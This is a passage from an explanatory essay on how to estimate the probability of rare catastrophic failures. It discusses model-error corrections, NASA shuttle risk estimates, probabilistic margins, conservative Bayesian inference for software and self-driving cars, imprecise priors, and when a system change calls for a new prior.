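0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶

The total is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so reducing the calculated risk from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² would make almost no difference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same criticism of particle physics. It quotes one physicist's mention of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which would require more certainty of having made no mistake than anyone can have.

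Most scientific arguments probably have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They distinguish slips in the calculation, models that leave out something important, and underlying theories that are wrong. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers' model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Long arguments also offer more chances to go wrong. One safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven needed about 30 steps to reach a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the analysis would have a 0.3% chance of containing one.

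The risk if the argument is flawed is itself a guess. If it were 10% in the example, the total risk would be 10⁻⁴, and if it were one in a million, the total would be 2 × 10⁻⁹. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use, yet their conclusion about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN depends on it. They suppose, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment and that its safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The risk if the argument is flawed would then have to be below 0.15%. They call it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument, although the 0.1% they used in their own example would meet that limit.

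The conclusion of a flawed argument may still be true, so the analyst should fall back on whatever they would have believed without the argument. That belief is another prior and needs its own support. Ord and colleagues, for example, regard the Brookhaven safety analysis as flawed because it ignored the fact that only people on surviving planets can examine the record. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and got a bound of 10⁻¹² per year, which is lower than the original. If Thomas is right about survival as evidence, the analysis may not have needed this correction.

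Still, refusing to guess how likely the argument is to be wrong means using the calculated risk as it stands, which assumes that the argument can't be wrong. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the Challenger launch with decisions about artificial intelligence, answers a similar objection by arguing that risk managers often have only imprecise and contested probabilities, and must work with them when they can't avoid a choice. A flaw in the argument could make the true risk lower as well as higher, but when the calculated risk is 10⁻⁹, the true risk can be at most 10⁻⁹ lower and could be far more than that higher.

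Using several independent arguments can reduce the risk that a flaw in one makes the conclusion wrong. The main safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider contains three such arguments. Any black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they could be dangerous only if they also lost their electric charge, which known physics makes unlikely. If they did lose it, either they would grow too slowly to matter or similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be 1 in a billion. But the arguments could depend on the same mistaken theory, just as one flood can disable several backup pumps, so the real chance is probably much higher.

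### The space shuttle

Ord and colleagues expect their correction to matter mainly when the calculated risk is tiny, since an extra one in a million hardly changes a risk of 1 in 100. But the shuttle's history suggests that analysts can miss much more risk than one in a million.

After the Challenger accident, Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

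NASA later estimated the chance of losing the vehicle and crew at different stages of the shuttle programme. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied NASA's risk model from the end of the programme to the shuttle as it was at key earlier flights. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes a newspaper report that gives the results as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next 16, and 1 in 90 by the end. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett) gives 1 in 12 for the first flight, from the same study.

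These figures depend on hindsight, because the model includes what engineers learned from the loss of Challenger and then of Columbia in 2003, when foam from the fuel tank damaged a wing. The flight record can't confirm the early figures either. One loss in 25 flights has about a 20% chance of happening whether the risk per flight is 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. The record is therefore a strong reason to reject the managers' figure, under which even one loss in 25 flights had a chance of only 1 in 4,000, but it is no reason to prefer NASA's retrospective estimate to the engineers'.

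*2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, describes an earlier version of the model, which combined fault trees with event trees that follow a failure through the mission. It put the risk of loss at 1 in 85 per flight, with a 90% interval from 1 in 123 to 1 in 59. Hamlin and colleagues consider this consistent with the two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. The agreement is weak support for the model, because NASA had revised it in light of the Columbia accident, and the 1 in 85 applied to the improved shuttle of 2009, while most of the 129 flights used earlier versions.

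Benjamin and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the early risk a careful analysis would have missed at the time. They recalculated the risk as if neither accident had happened, replacing the early risks from debris and booster failure with the much lower values estimated for the end of the programme. Just before Challenger's last flight, the full risk was about five times the recalculated one. If the full risk was 1 in 10, a detailed analysis in 1986 might therefore have given about 1 in 50. This assumes that analysts would have thought the original boosters as safe as the redesigned ones, which nobody can check.

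Even so, 1 in 50 is 2,000 times the managers' figure. On these numbers, most of the managers' error came from not having a proper analysis, and causes that such an analysis would have underestimated account for only the remaining factor of five. Jones (2021), in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, traces the lack of analysis to the Moon programme. After an early NASA analysis gave Apollo less than a 5% chance of success, the agency's administrator stopped numerical risk assessment for fear that such figures could do harm.

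In 1983 a consultant, R. K. Weatherwax, used failure data to estimate the space shuttle's risk at about 1 in 35, although the programme's manager said in 2011 that there had been no way to know the real risk at the time. Engineers also knew before the accidents that cold could make O-rings fail and that foam could damage the shuttle, so Benjamin and colleagues call both causes underappreciated rather than unknown. A catch-all for unlisted causes wouldn't have covered them, so an analyst also has to allow for listed causes whose probabilities are far too low.

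Human error is a common reason why estimated failure probabilities are too low. *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems* (Williams, Ross and Nieberding) examined more than 50 failures and other serious incidents, mostly of rockets and spacecraft, and found that human mistakes were behind most of them. In 1999, for example, a rocket tumbled because someone had entered a wrong number in its flight software and the people checking the software had missed it. A fault tree built from component failure rates has no obvious place for such a mistake.

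### Margins for unknown and underappreciated causes

Engineers routinely hold back reserves of money, time and weight for surprises, and Benjamin and colleagues propose doing the same with probability. The analyst multiplies the calculated risk by a ratio taken from earlier programmes. If the ratio is five and the greatest acceptable risk is 1 in 100, the calculated risk must be no more than 1 in 500. These are their ratios for systems early in their working lives:

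| System | Total risk divided by known risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Delta rocket | 1 | Launch failures |
| Atlas rocket | 3 | Launch failures |
| Space shuttle | 5 | Retrospective risk model |
| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 | Core-melt accidents compared with a 1975 prediction |
| Molniya and Soyuz rockets | 10 | Launch failures |

Delta was developed from Thor, an earlier rocket whose failures had already exposed many of the problems. Soviet engineers developed Molniya and Soyuz under extreme time pressure. In guidelines based on such differences, Benjamin and colleagues suggest roughly doubling the calculated risk for a new system that uses familiar technology and whose managers put safety first. They suggest multiplying it by about five for a novel system built in a hurry by a hierarchical organisation, and by up to ten in extreme cases. They add no margin once a system has operated at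 least 125 times and its risk has clearly levelled off.

There is good evidence that new systems are riskier than mature ones. Among launch systems introduced between 1957 and 1998, about 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches. But this comparison measures how much rockets improved, and that is only indirect evidence of how much a risk analysis would have missed. Nobody had done such an analysis for most of these rockets, so Benjamin and colleagues inferred the known risk from later failure rates. They estimated the early failure rate from the number of launches it took to reach ten failures, which was 19 for Atlas. They acknowledge that other methods give significantly different results.

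The reactor ratio does compare a prediction with experience. The Reactor Safety Study predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, and the world's reactors had three core-melt accidents in about 15,000, which is four times the predicted rate. But with only three accidents, the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.8 to 12, which includes 1, so the prediction might have been right. The ratio of ten comes from counting only the first 4,000 reactor-years, which included two of the three accidents. The prediction was also for American reactors, and one of the accidents, Chernobyl, was at a Soviet one.

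Evidence supports raising the calculated risk, but the exact size of the increase is largely a convention. The guidelines double the calculated risk for systems like Delta, although Delta's own ratio was one. Benjamin and colleagues used the same few programmes to choose the categories and to set their values, so the good fit to those programmes doesn't test either choice. The list omits Apollo, whose calculated risk seems to have been far too high. Benjamin and colleagues offer the ratios as an indication of typical size, to be replaced where better data exist.

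A multiplier also behaves very differently from the model-error formula. The table compares a multiplier of five with the formula, using Ord and colleagues' example values of 1 in 1,000 for both the chance of a flaw and the risk given a flaw.

| Calculated risk | Multiplied by five | With the model-error formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | about 1 in 91,000 |
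| 1 in a billion | 1 in 200 million | about 1 in a million |

For a new and complex system with a calculated risk of around 1 in 100, a multiplier of two to five is a reasonable starting point. No evidence supports using it at 1 in a billion, because none of the programmes it came from had a risk anywhere near that low. At that level, the chance that the whole argument is wrong matters more, and an analyst has to defend a minimum risk directly. Neither the multiplier nor a minimum risk would have fixed the shuttle managers' figure, and Benjamin and colleagues say their ratios don't apply to an analysis that leaves out important known risks.

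It is also unclear how quickly a margin should shrink. Benjamin and colleagues find that the total risk typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers removed each cause once a failure had revealed it. But Hamlin finds that the shuttle's risk hardly changed over its first 25 flights and then fell in steps, mainly after the two accidents. Flights without a failure can be evidence that the risk was low all along, but they don't remove any of its causes. The risk can also rise again. More than 85 flights into the programme, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, and the change raised the chance of losing a shuttle by about 80%, according to the retrospective estimate.

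## What can be concluded when only part of a prior can be defended?

The confident engineer's prior for the reactor protection system, Beta(1, 9,999), assigns a probability to every range of values of p, and nobody could justify all of them. An engineer might defend one statement, such as 90% confidence that p is at most 1 in 10,000, and admit that the rest of the curve came from a convenient formula. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the statement the assessor can defend. Every prior that agrees with it is updated on the same record, and the worst result is reported.

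Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced the method in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. Their main example is the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The plant's safety case originally required its protection software to have a p no worse than 10⁻⁴, but experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review then found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system could support a stronger claim. At one stage people seemed to reason that, since they were fairly confident of 10⁻⁴, they could treat 10⁻³ as certain. Bishop and colleagues wanted to know whether such reasoning can ever be valid.

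### Why the worst prior has two points

Suppose that the assessor is 90% confident that p is at most 10⁻⁴. Before any tests, the worst prior puts the 90% exactly at 10⁻⁴ and the other 10% at p = 1. Its mean is

0.9 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.1

Without tests, the result cannot be lower than the assessor's doubt. To reach a result of 10⁻³, the assessor would have to be 99.91% confident that p is at most 10⁻⁴.

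A single success rules out p = 1, which changes the worst prior, but Bishop and colleagues prove that after a clean record it still has only two points. It puts all of the 10% at one value of p because, if the 10% were spread over several values, a clean record would shift it towards the lower ones and improve the estimate. For the same reason, it puts all of the 90% at one value, 10⁻⁴, which is the highest allowed and worsens the estimate most.

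The 10% does most harm at an intermediate value, z. A system with a very high p would almost certainly have failed during the tests, and one with a p barely above 10⁻⁴ adds little risk. If y is the stated bound and x is the assessor's doubt, the posterior mean after n failure-free demands is

[(1 − x) × y × (1 − y)^n + x × z × (1 − z)^n] / [(1 − x) × (1 − y)^n + x × (1 − z)^n]

and the worst z is the one that makes this largest. For 1,000 demands, with y at 10⁻⁴ and x at 0.1, it is about 1.14 × 10⁻³. A system with that p has a 32% chance of producing the clean record, compared with 90.5% for a system at 10⁻⁴. The calculation is then

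0.9 × 0.905 ≈ 0.814

0.1 × 0.320 = 0.032

(0.814 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.032 × 1.14 × 10⁻³)/(0.814 + 0.032) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁴

After 1,000 demands without a failure, the worst estimate falls from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 7,200. About 45 would have brought it below 1 in 1,000. The informal reasoning at Sizewell B therefore works after a little testing, provided that the 90% is sound and the tests are independent and representative.

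The worst prior depends on the question and the record, so an assessor can't find it once and reuse it. Before testing, the worst prior puts 10% of its probability at p = 1. If the assessor kept that prior after one success, the success would rule out p = 1 and the estimate would fall to 10⁻⁴. The worst estimate after one success is actually about 2.6%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that reusing a prior for a different question about the same record can cause the same mistake. The prior that gives the worst mean can give too optimistic an answer about the probability that p is below some bound, and vice versa.

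### The floor, and the possibility of no faults

More testing brings the worst estimate closer to 10⁻⁴ but never below it. The assessor has not said how the 90% is distributed between zero and 10⁻⁴, so the worst prior can put all of it at 10⁻⁴. Bishop and colleagues accept that this prior is too cautious to represent a real expert, who would expect a long enough failure-free record to support any claim.

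They remove the floor by letting the assessor also state a probability of fault-freeness, which is the probability that the system contains no relevant fault and p is therefore exactly zero. In the last column of this table, the assessor gives 50% to fault-freeness and 40% to a p between zero and 10⁻⁴, so the probability that p is at most 10⁻⁴ is still 90%.

| Failure-free demands | Worst mean with 90% on p ≤ 10⁻⁴ | Worst mean if 50% of this is on p = 0 |
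|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000 | 1.04 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100,000 | 1.004 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

After 100,000 demands without a failure, the most pessimistic place to put the 40% is at a failure probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, because a system that fails once in 10,000 demands would almost certainly have failed by then.

A probability of fault-freeness is especially useful for long-lived systems. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that a system with a 90% probability of having no relevant faults has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long people use it. For an airliner fleet, this gives about the same assurance as the target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, which no feasible test could support. Strigini and Povyakalo expect regulators would also want evidence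 about the other 10%, in case the system does have a fault and it causes frequent failures.

They also calculate the lowest possible chance of future success using only the probability that the system has no faults. If that probability is 50% and the system has run for a year without failing, its chance of another year without failure is at least 83%. If the probability is 90%, the chance is at least 97%. For much longer future periods, the guaranteed minimum falls towards the original 50% or 90%.

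Haldane's 1932 prior also put 50% on "never fails" and spread the other 50% uniformly over all possible failure probabilities. After 1,000 clean demands, it gave a 1 in a million chance of failure. If the other 50% is instead arranged to make that chance as high as possible, the result is 1 in 3,600, about 280 times higher. Strigini and Povyakalo say the uniform spread is deceptively cautious. It implies that a faulty system fails half the time on average, so even a short clean record makes faults look very unlikely.

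The probability of fault-freeness needs evidence too. Bishop and colleagues think an expert can more easily argue that a simple, formally verified program may be completely right than that a complex one is wrong but has a tiny p. An assessor might also count how many earlier products from the same developers turned out to have no faults. But a long run without trouble doesn't prove that a product was fault-free, so Strigini and Povyakalo suggest replacing zero with a very small p, which they call "quasi-fault-freeness". This brings back a floor, but a much lower one. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues develop the argument from similar earlier systems in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*. Littlewood and Strigini proposed testing the whole approach by experiment, from the assessment of fault-freeness to the predictions that follow from it, in *Evaluating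 the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014).

### Self-driving cars and a few failures

Early versions of the method dealt only with records with no failures, which suits a reactor protection system but not a fleet of cars. Zhao and colleagues extended it to records with a few failures and applied it to self-driving cars. They treat each mile as an independent trial with the same small chance of a fatal accident. For human drivers in the United States, that chance was about 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile in 2013. In their hypothetical example, a manufacturer aims for a chance 100 times smaller.

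The assessor states a level of confidence, θ, that the cars have met this goal. The assessor also assumes that the fatality rate can't be below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because even a car with perfect software can have a tyre or engine fail. The question is how many miles the cars must drive before the assessor can be 95% sure that they are at least as safe as human drivers. If there are no fatalities, the worst prior puts θ exactly at the goal, g, and the rest just above the human rate, h. The cars then need to drive about

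ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ)/(h − g)

miles, where 19 is the odds corresponding to 95% confidence. This comes to 69 million miles if θ is 90% and 476 million if θ is 10%. A widely cited study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, used classical statistics with no prior and required 275 million.

A conservative method can therefore require less testing than a method with no prior, and here it does whenever θ is above about 50%. But the 69 million miles only raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%, so the assessor had most of that confidence before the test began. No mileage can support a claim that the cars are safer than the manufacturer's goal, for the same reason that the reactor estimate has a floor.

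The comparison is very different for fatalities. The table shows how many miles would give 95% confidence in each of two bounds on the fatality rate. The conservative method uses θ = 90%.

| Fatalities | Bound per mile | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | Conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.15 billion | 0.95 billion | 3.88 billion |
| 43 | 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.40 billion | 6.33 billion | 78.9 billion |

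After a fatality, the worst prior moves the 90% from the goal down to the lower limit, 10⁻¹⁵. At that rate, even one death in several billion miles would be extremely unlikely, so the death counts heavily against the belief that the cars are very safe. Zhao and colleagues defend the extra miles as in the interest of public safety. But the size of the increase depends on the lower limit, which hardly matters when there are no fatalities. Raising it from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² would cut the 3.88 billion miles to about 2.2 billion. Without a lower limit, no amount of driving would be enough after a fatality.

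The 90% is also hard to justify for cars that rely on machine learning, since engineers can't verify such software as they would a simple program. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a separate, simpler safety system that can stop the car and that engineers can check by conventional means. They reject using the falling rate at which human safety drivers take over as evidence, because drivers sometimes intervene needlessly or miss real dangers, and the latest software update may have made the car worse. In an earlier version of the study, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues call the problem of supporting strong enough prior beliefs unsolved.

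### Defending more than one number

Salako and Muhammad (2025) solve a more general version of the problem in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The assessor states probabilities for any number of ranges of p, and wants the lowest probability of completing the next m demands without a failure, given a record of successes and failures. The worst prior puts all the probability in each range at a single point. If the record has no failures, one value of p reduces the probability of success the most, and each point is as close to that value as its range allows. If the record includes failures, there is also a lower value of p that the points move away from.

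Their solution shows how much an ordinary Bayesian result depends on the shape of the prior. With a uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands give a 99% chance of getting through the next 46. If the assessor can defend only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges (up to 10⁻⁶, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴), the same claim requires 46,861 failure-free demands. Salako and Muhammad try two other claims and two other positions for the upper boundary, and the requirement stays between about 39,000 and 52,000. Assuming the uniform prior's shape within the ranges therefore reduces the required testing by about nine-tenths.

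If the assessor divides the same prior into more and narrower ranges, the conservative answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one. An assessor can therefore use anything from one defended number to a complete prior, and each further belief that the evidence supports makes the answer less cautious.

After a failure, one defended number is not enough to give a useful bound on reliability. Suppose an assessor has stated only 90% confidence that p is at most 10⁻⁴, and the system fails once in a million demands. The worst prior puts the 90% at p = 0, which the failure rules out, and the other 10% can be placed arbitrarily close to p = 1. The worst-case probability that the next demand succeeds is therefore zero, despite 999,999 successes. Salako and Muhammad show that avoiding this requires stated confidence in at least three ranges of p, with evidence that the software is very reliable but also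 that it is not perfect.

They call the complaint that this is too conservative "misguided", because the method can only use the beliefs the assessor supplied. That is logically right, but in practice the assessor learns almost nothing about the system from an answer of zero, and should go back and ask what else the evidence supports.

### Keeping the whole set of priors

Philosophers and statisticians who work on imprecise probability also use sets of priors, but keep the whole set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members each hold one prior and update it separately by Bayes' theorem. In the reactor example, the members agree only in being 90% confident that p is at most 10⁻⁴. Their mean estimates run from 10⁻⁵ to 0.1 before the test and from zero to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ after 1,000 clean demands, and conservative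 inference reports only the upper end.

The full range of answers shows how much the result still depends on which prior in the set is used, which the worst case alone would hide. The range can also fail to settle a decision, because some priors may support approving the system and others rejecting it. Conservative inference avoids this by checking whether the worst answer is still acceptable.

A committee that starts with no agreement learns nothing. Suppose that p is either 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻², and that the members' probabilities for 10⁻⁴ cover everything from 0 to 1. A thousand demands without a failure favour 10⁻⁴ by about 21,000 to 1, but a member who started at 0 stays there, and members who started close enough to 0 remain close to it. The range still runs from 0 to 1 after the test, as it would after any number of demands. Philosophers call this belief inertia. *Judicious Judgment Meets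 Unsettling Updating* (2017) states more generally that people who update this way without prior information can't learn from evidence of any strength.

A little agreement among the priors can solve the problem. If every prior in the set includes at least a 1% chance that the failure probability is 10⁻⁴, that chance rises to at least 99.5% in all of them after the 1,000 demands. The statistician Peter Walley accepted that nothing can be learned from total ignorance and recommended sets of priors that stop just short of it. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, argues that a lack of evidence never requires anyone to spread their belief over the whole range from 0 to 1, partly because doing so can make learning impossible. Others would remove priors that gave the observed evidence an extremely low probability, though nobody has worked out the details. Bradley (2022), in *How to be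 an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia does not affect a large class of imprecise beliefs.

The floor in conservative inference is a smaller-scale case of belief inertia, because the assessor starts with no view about how the 90% probability is spread below 10⁻⁴.

### Too cautious, or not cautious enough?

Winkler and colleagues object that deliberately pessimistic inputs can mislead later calculations. Another objection is that the worst case may be too extreme to be useful. Strigini and Povyakalo concede that erring towards pessimism avoids dangerous mistakes but may leave a prediction useless. The thesis *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* acknowledges "excessive conservatism" in some of its results and suggests ways to reduce it. Zhao and colleagues reply that even a disappointing result shows where the evidence falls short of the claim. This second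 objection has little force for the reactor's clean record, since 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ is only slightly above the assessor's own bound, but it has much more force after a failure.

Strigini and Povyakalo defend even the sudden collapse in confidence after a failure. If software that everyone thought free of faults fails, engineers normally withdraw it and look for the fault, and the old argument for its safety no longer holds. This reasoning fits a protection system that should never fail, but not a fleet of cars that everyone expects to have some fatal accidents.

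A more serious worry is how much the conclusion depends on the one belief the assessor supplies. The table shows the worst mean for five different statements of that belief.

| Stated belief | Before testing | After 1,000 failure-free demands |
|---|---|---|
| 50% that p ≤ 10⁻⁴ | 0.5 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 90% that p ≤ 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 99% that p ≤ 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | 1.04 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 90% that p ≤ 10⁻³ | 0.1 | 1.04 × 10⁻³ |
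| 90% that p ≤ 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

The level of confidence matters most before testing, but the bound matters more after the 1,000 demands. Experts tend to be overconfident, but if an expert who claimed 90% should have claimed only 50%, the final figure would be too low by a factor of less than three. If the bound should have been 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁴, the figure would be too low by a factor of more than seven. An assessor who doubts a bound should therefore state a weaker one, even though this raises the floor.

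The guarantee also covers only the choice of prior. Salako and Zhao apply conservative inference to an assessor who suspects that test results may not be independent. They start with a complete prior for p, but allow a 5% probability that failures cluster. As clean demands accumulate, the worst-case confidence that p is below 10⁻⁴ rises at first, but eventually falls towards zero. With extreme clustering, software with p just above 10⁻⁴ has a 99.99% chance of a clean record of any length, while independent demands would sooner or later produce a failure. A long enough clean record is therefore more likely under clustering than under independence. In preliminary results, allowing some probability that the software has no faults greatly reduced the problem.

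An ordinary prior depends on its assumptions at least as much, but the dependence is harder to see. Strigini and Povyakalo recommend using a complete prior when there are strong reasons for it, and comparing its result with the worst case to see how much the result depends on that prior. The confident engineer's prior gives a 63% probability that p is at most 10⁻⁴. If that is all the engineer can defend, the worst estimate after 1,000 demands without a failure is about 1 in 3,600. The full prior gave 1 in 11,000, so a regulator could ask what evidence supports the threefold difference.

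## When does a change in the system call for a new prior?

A prior describes one system at one time. Engineers later replace parts, operators use the equipment in new ways, and researchers discover failure modes nobody had considered. An analyst can keep applying Bayes' theorem, and the arithmetic will still look sound even if the answer no longer describes the system in service.

### What updating takes for granted

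Philosophers call the general rule behind Bayesian updating conditionalisation. When evidence E arrives, the new probability of any statement X is its old probability given E:

P_new(X) = P_old(X and E)/P_old(E)

The analyst removes the possibilities that E rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest by a common factor. Applying this rule with the failure record as E gives Bayes' theorem for p.

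The rule assumes that p means the same thing before and after the evidence. When the relay maker replaced moving contacts with a solid-state circuit, "the chance that the relay fails" came to refer to a different quantity. The rule also assumes a fixed list of possibilities, because it works by scaling old probabilities, and a cause of failure that was never on the list has no old probability to scale. The evidence must also bear on the quantity the prior describes, so the demands must come from the same system in the same use.

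### Four kinds of change

Some changes are gradual, as when a relay's contacts wear and p rises slowly with age. A model can account for this by letting p vary over time. A simple version cuts the weight of every past demand by 10% a year. At 10,000 demands a year, the record then never counts for more than about 100,000 demands. The 10% is a judgment about how fast the relay can change, and this discounting doesn't help if the change is sudden.

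A change in use or environment can alter p even if the equipment stays the same. Suppose a system fails on one in a million routine demands and on one in 1,000 difficult ones. If 0.1% of demands are difficult, p is about 2 × 10⁻⁶. If the plant starts to operate differently and 5% are difficult, p rises to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. To recalculate p from the new proportions, an analyst needs separate estimates for the two kinds of demand, not just the overall record. Even those estimates don't cover a kind of demand that has never occurred before.

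A redesign changes the equipment, so the old record becomes evidence about a related but different system. A model can account for the redesign only if someone has specified how the new version's failure probability, p, relates to the old one's, and no one can infer that relationship from the old record.

When engineers recognise a new way for an unchanged system to fail, p hasn't changed and the whole record still applies. A long record without failures nearly rules out a fault that would cause them often, but it is little evidence against a fault that would cause them rarely, and none against one that needs conditions absent from every demand so far. To allow for such faults, the engineers need a new prior that includes them, and they can then update it on the full record.

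### A fault in the new version

After a redesign, the old record gives much less protection. Suppose the first version of a protection system started with a Beta(1, 10,000) prior and has handled 100,000 demands without a failure. Its posterior is Beta(1, 110,000), with a mean of 9 × 10⁻⁶. The maker then releases a second version. Engineers who have studied the changes are 95% sure that it behaves like the first, and give a 5% chance to a new fault that makes it fail once in 1,000 demands. The mean for the new version is

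0.95 × 9.1 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.05 × 10⁻³ ≈ 5.9 × 10⁻⁵

This is more than six times the old mean, and about 85% of it comes from the possible fault. Now suppose the new version handles 1,000 demands without failing. It would do so 37% of the time with the fault and 99% of the time without it, so the probability of the fault falls to

0.05 × 0.368/(0.05 × 0.368 + 0.95 × 0.991) ≈ 1.9%

and the mean to

0.019 × 10⁻³ + 0.981 × 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁵

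The table compares these figures with those of an analyst who ignores the redesign and keeps updating the old distribution.

| Record of the new version | Mean from the old distribution | Mean from the new prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 clean demands | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5,000 clean demands | 8.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 clean demands, then a failure | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ |

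After about 5,000 clean demands, the new version's estimate falls to where the old version's stood. The two approaches differ most after a failure. With the old distribution, the estimate only doubles, and the analyst would probably attribute the failure to bad luck. With the new prior, the failure raises the probability of the fault to 68%, and the estimate is 38 times higher.

The new prior is only as reliable as the 5% and the 1 in 1,000, which might come from the maker's experience with earlier releases. If the possible fault caused a failure only once in 10,000 demands, the new version's mean would be 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, and 1,000 demands without a failure would hardly lower it. The 95% is also generous, because it gives the new version full credit for the old record. How much credit to give needs a separate argument.

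### Why the data seldom give a warning

When failures are rare, the data usually won't contradict the old prior, even if a change in the system has made it wrong. If a change raises the failure probability p a hundredfold, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, the system will still get through 1,000 demands without a failure about 90% of the time. It would take about 30,000 demands at the new rate to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

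Checks for a conflict between prior and data work better on common events. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) builds one into a safety model for underwater vehicles. Experts give a range for a probability and a range for how many observations that estimate should count as. Suppose they put the chance that a vehicle enters an unsafe state during a manoeuvre at 10–20%, and count this as equivalent to observing between 10 and 100 manoeuvres. If the vehicle enters an unsafe state in 8 of the next 50 manoeuvres, the range narrows to 12–19%. If it does so in 30 of them, the range widens to 27–53%, and the operators can see that something is wrong with the experts' judgment or with the vehicle.

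Zhao and colleagues use this check only for events that occur often enough to produce data, and use conservative Bayesian inference for catastrophic failures. This suggests monitoring the precursors of catastrophic failures after a change. If a precursor used to occur on 1 demand in 100 and now occurs on 1 in 10, the increase should be clear within 100 demands. But a change can also add a way to fail that has no precursor, or none that anyone is recording.

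Zhao and colleagues point out that engineers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the failure data obsolete and leaves only failure-free data on the latest version. Under that policy, every current version has a clean record, however unreliable it is, so only the length of the record is informative. The discarded failures may still be evidence about the designers. If three successive versions each failed within 1,000 demands, that is a reason to doubt the fourth, even though none of those failures belongs to its record.

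*Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) summarises a formal rule for abandoning a prior, proposed by the decision theorist Ortoleva. A person holds several candidate priors and uses the most probable one. If an event occurs that this prior gave less than some threshold probability, the person drops it, updates the probabilities of all the candidates, and adopts the one that is now most probable. With a threshold of 1%, a failure in the new version's first 1,000 demands would trigger the rule, because the old distribution gives it a probability of 0.9%. A record with no failures would trigger it only after about 11 million demands. The rule also needs a rival prior that someone drew up beforehand. It is a sensible response to a surprise, but when p has risen from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ there will probably be no surprise. The decision to re-elicit therefore has to rest mainly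 on what engineers know about the change.

### What the betting argument supports

Many philosophers would object that replacing a prior is irrational because conditionalisation is the only coherent way to change one's mind. Their best-known argument uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person considers individually fair but that together lose money whatever happens. David Lewis devised the Dutch book argument for conditionalisation, and Paul Teller published it in 1973.

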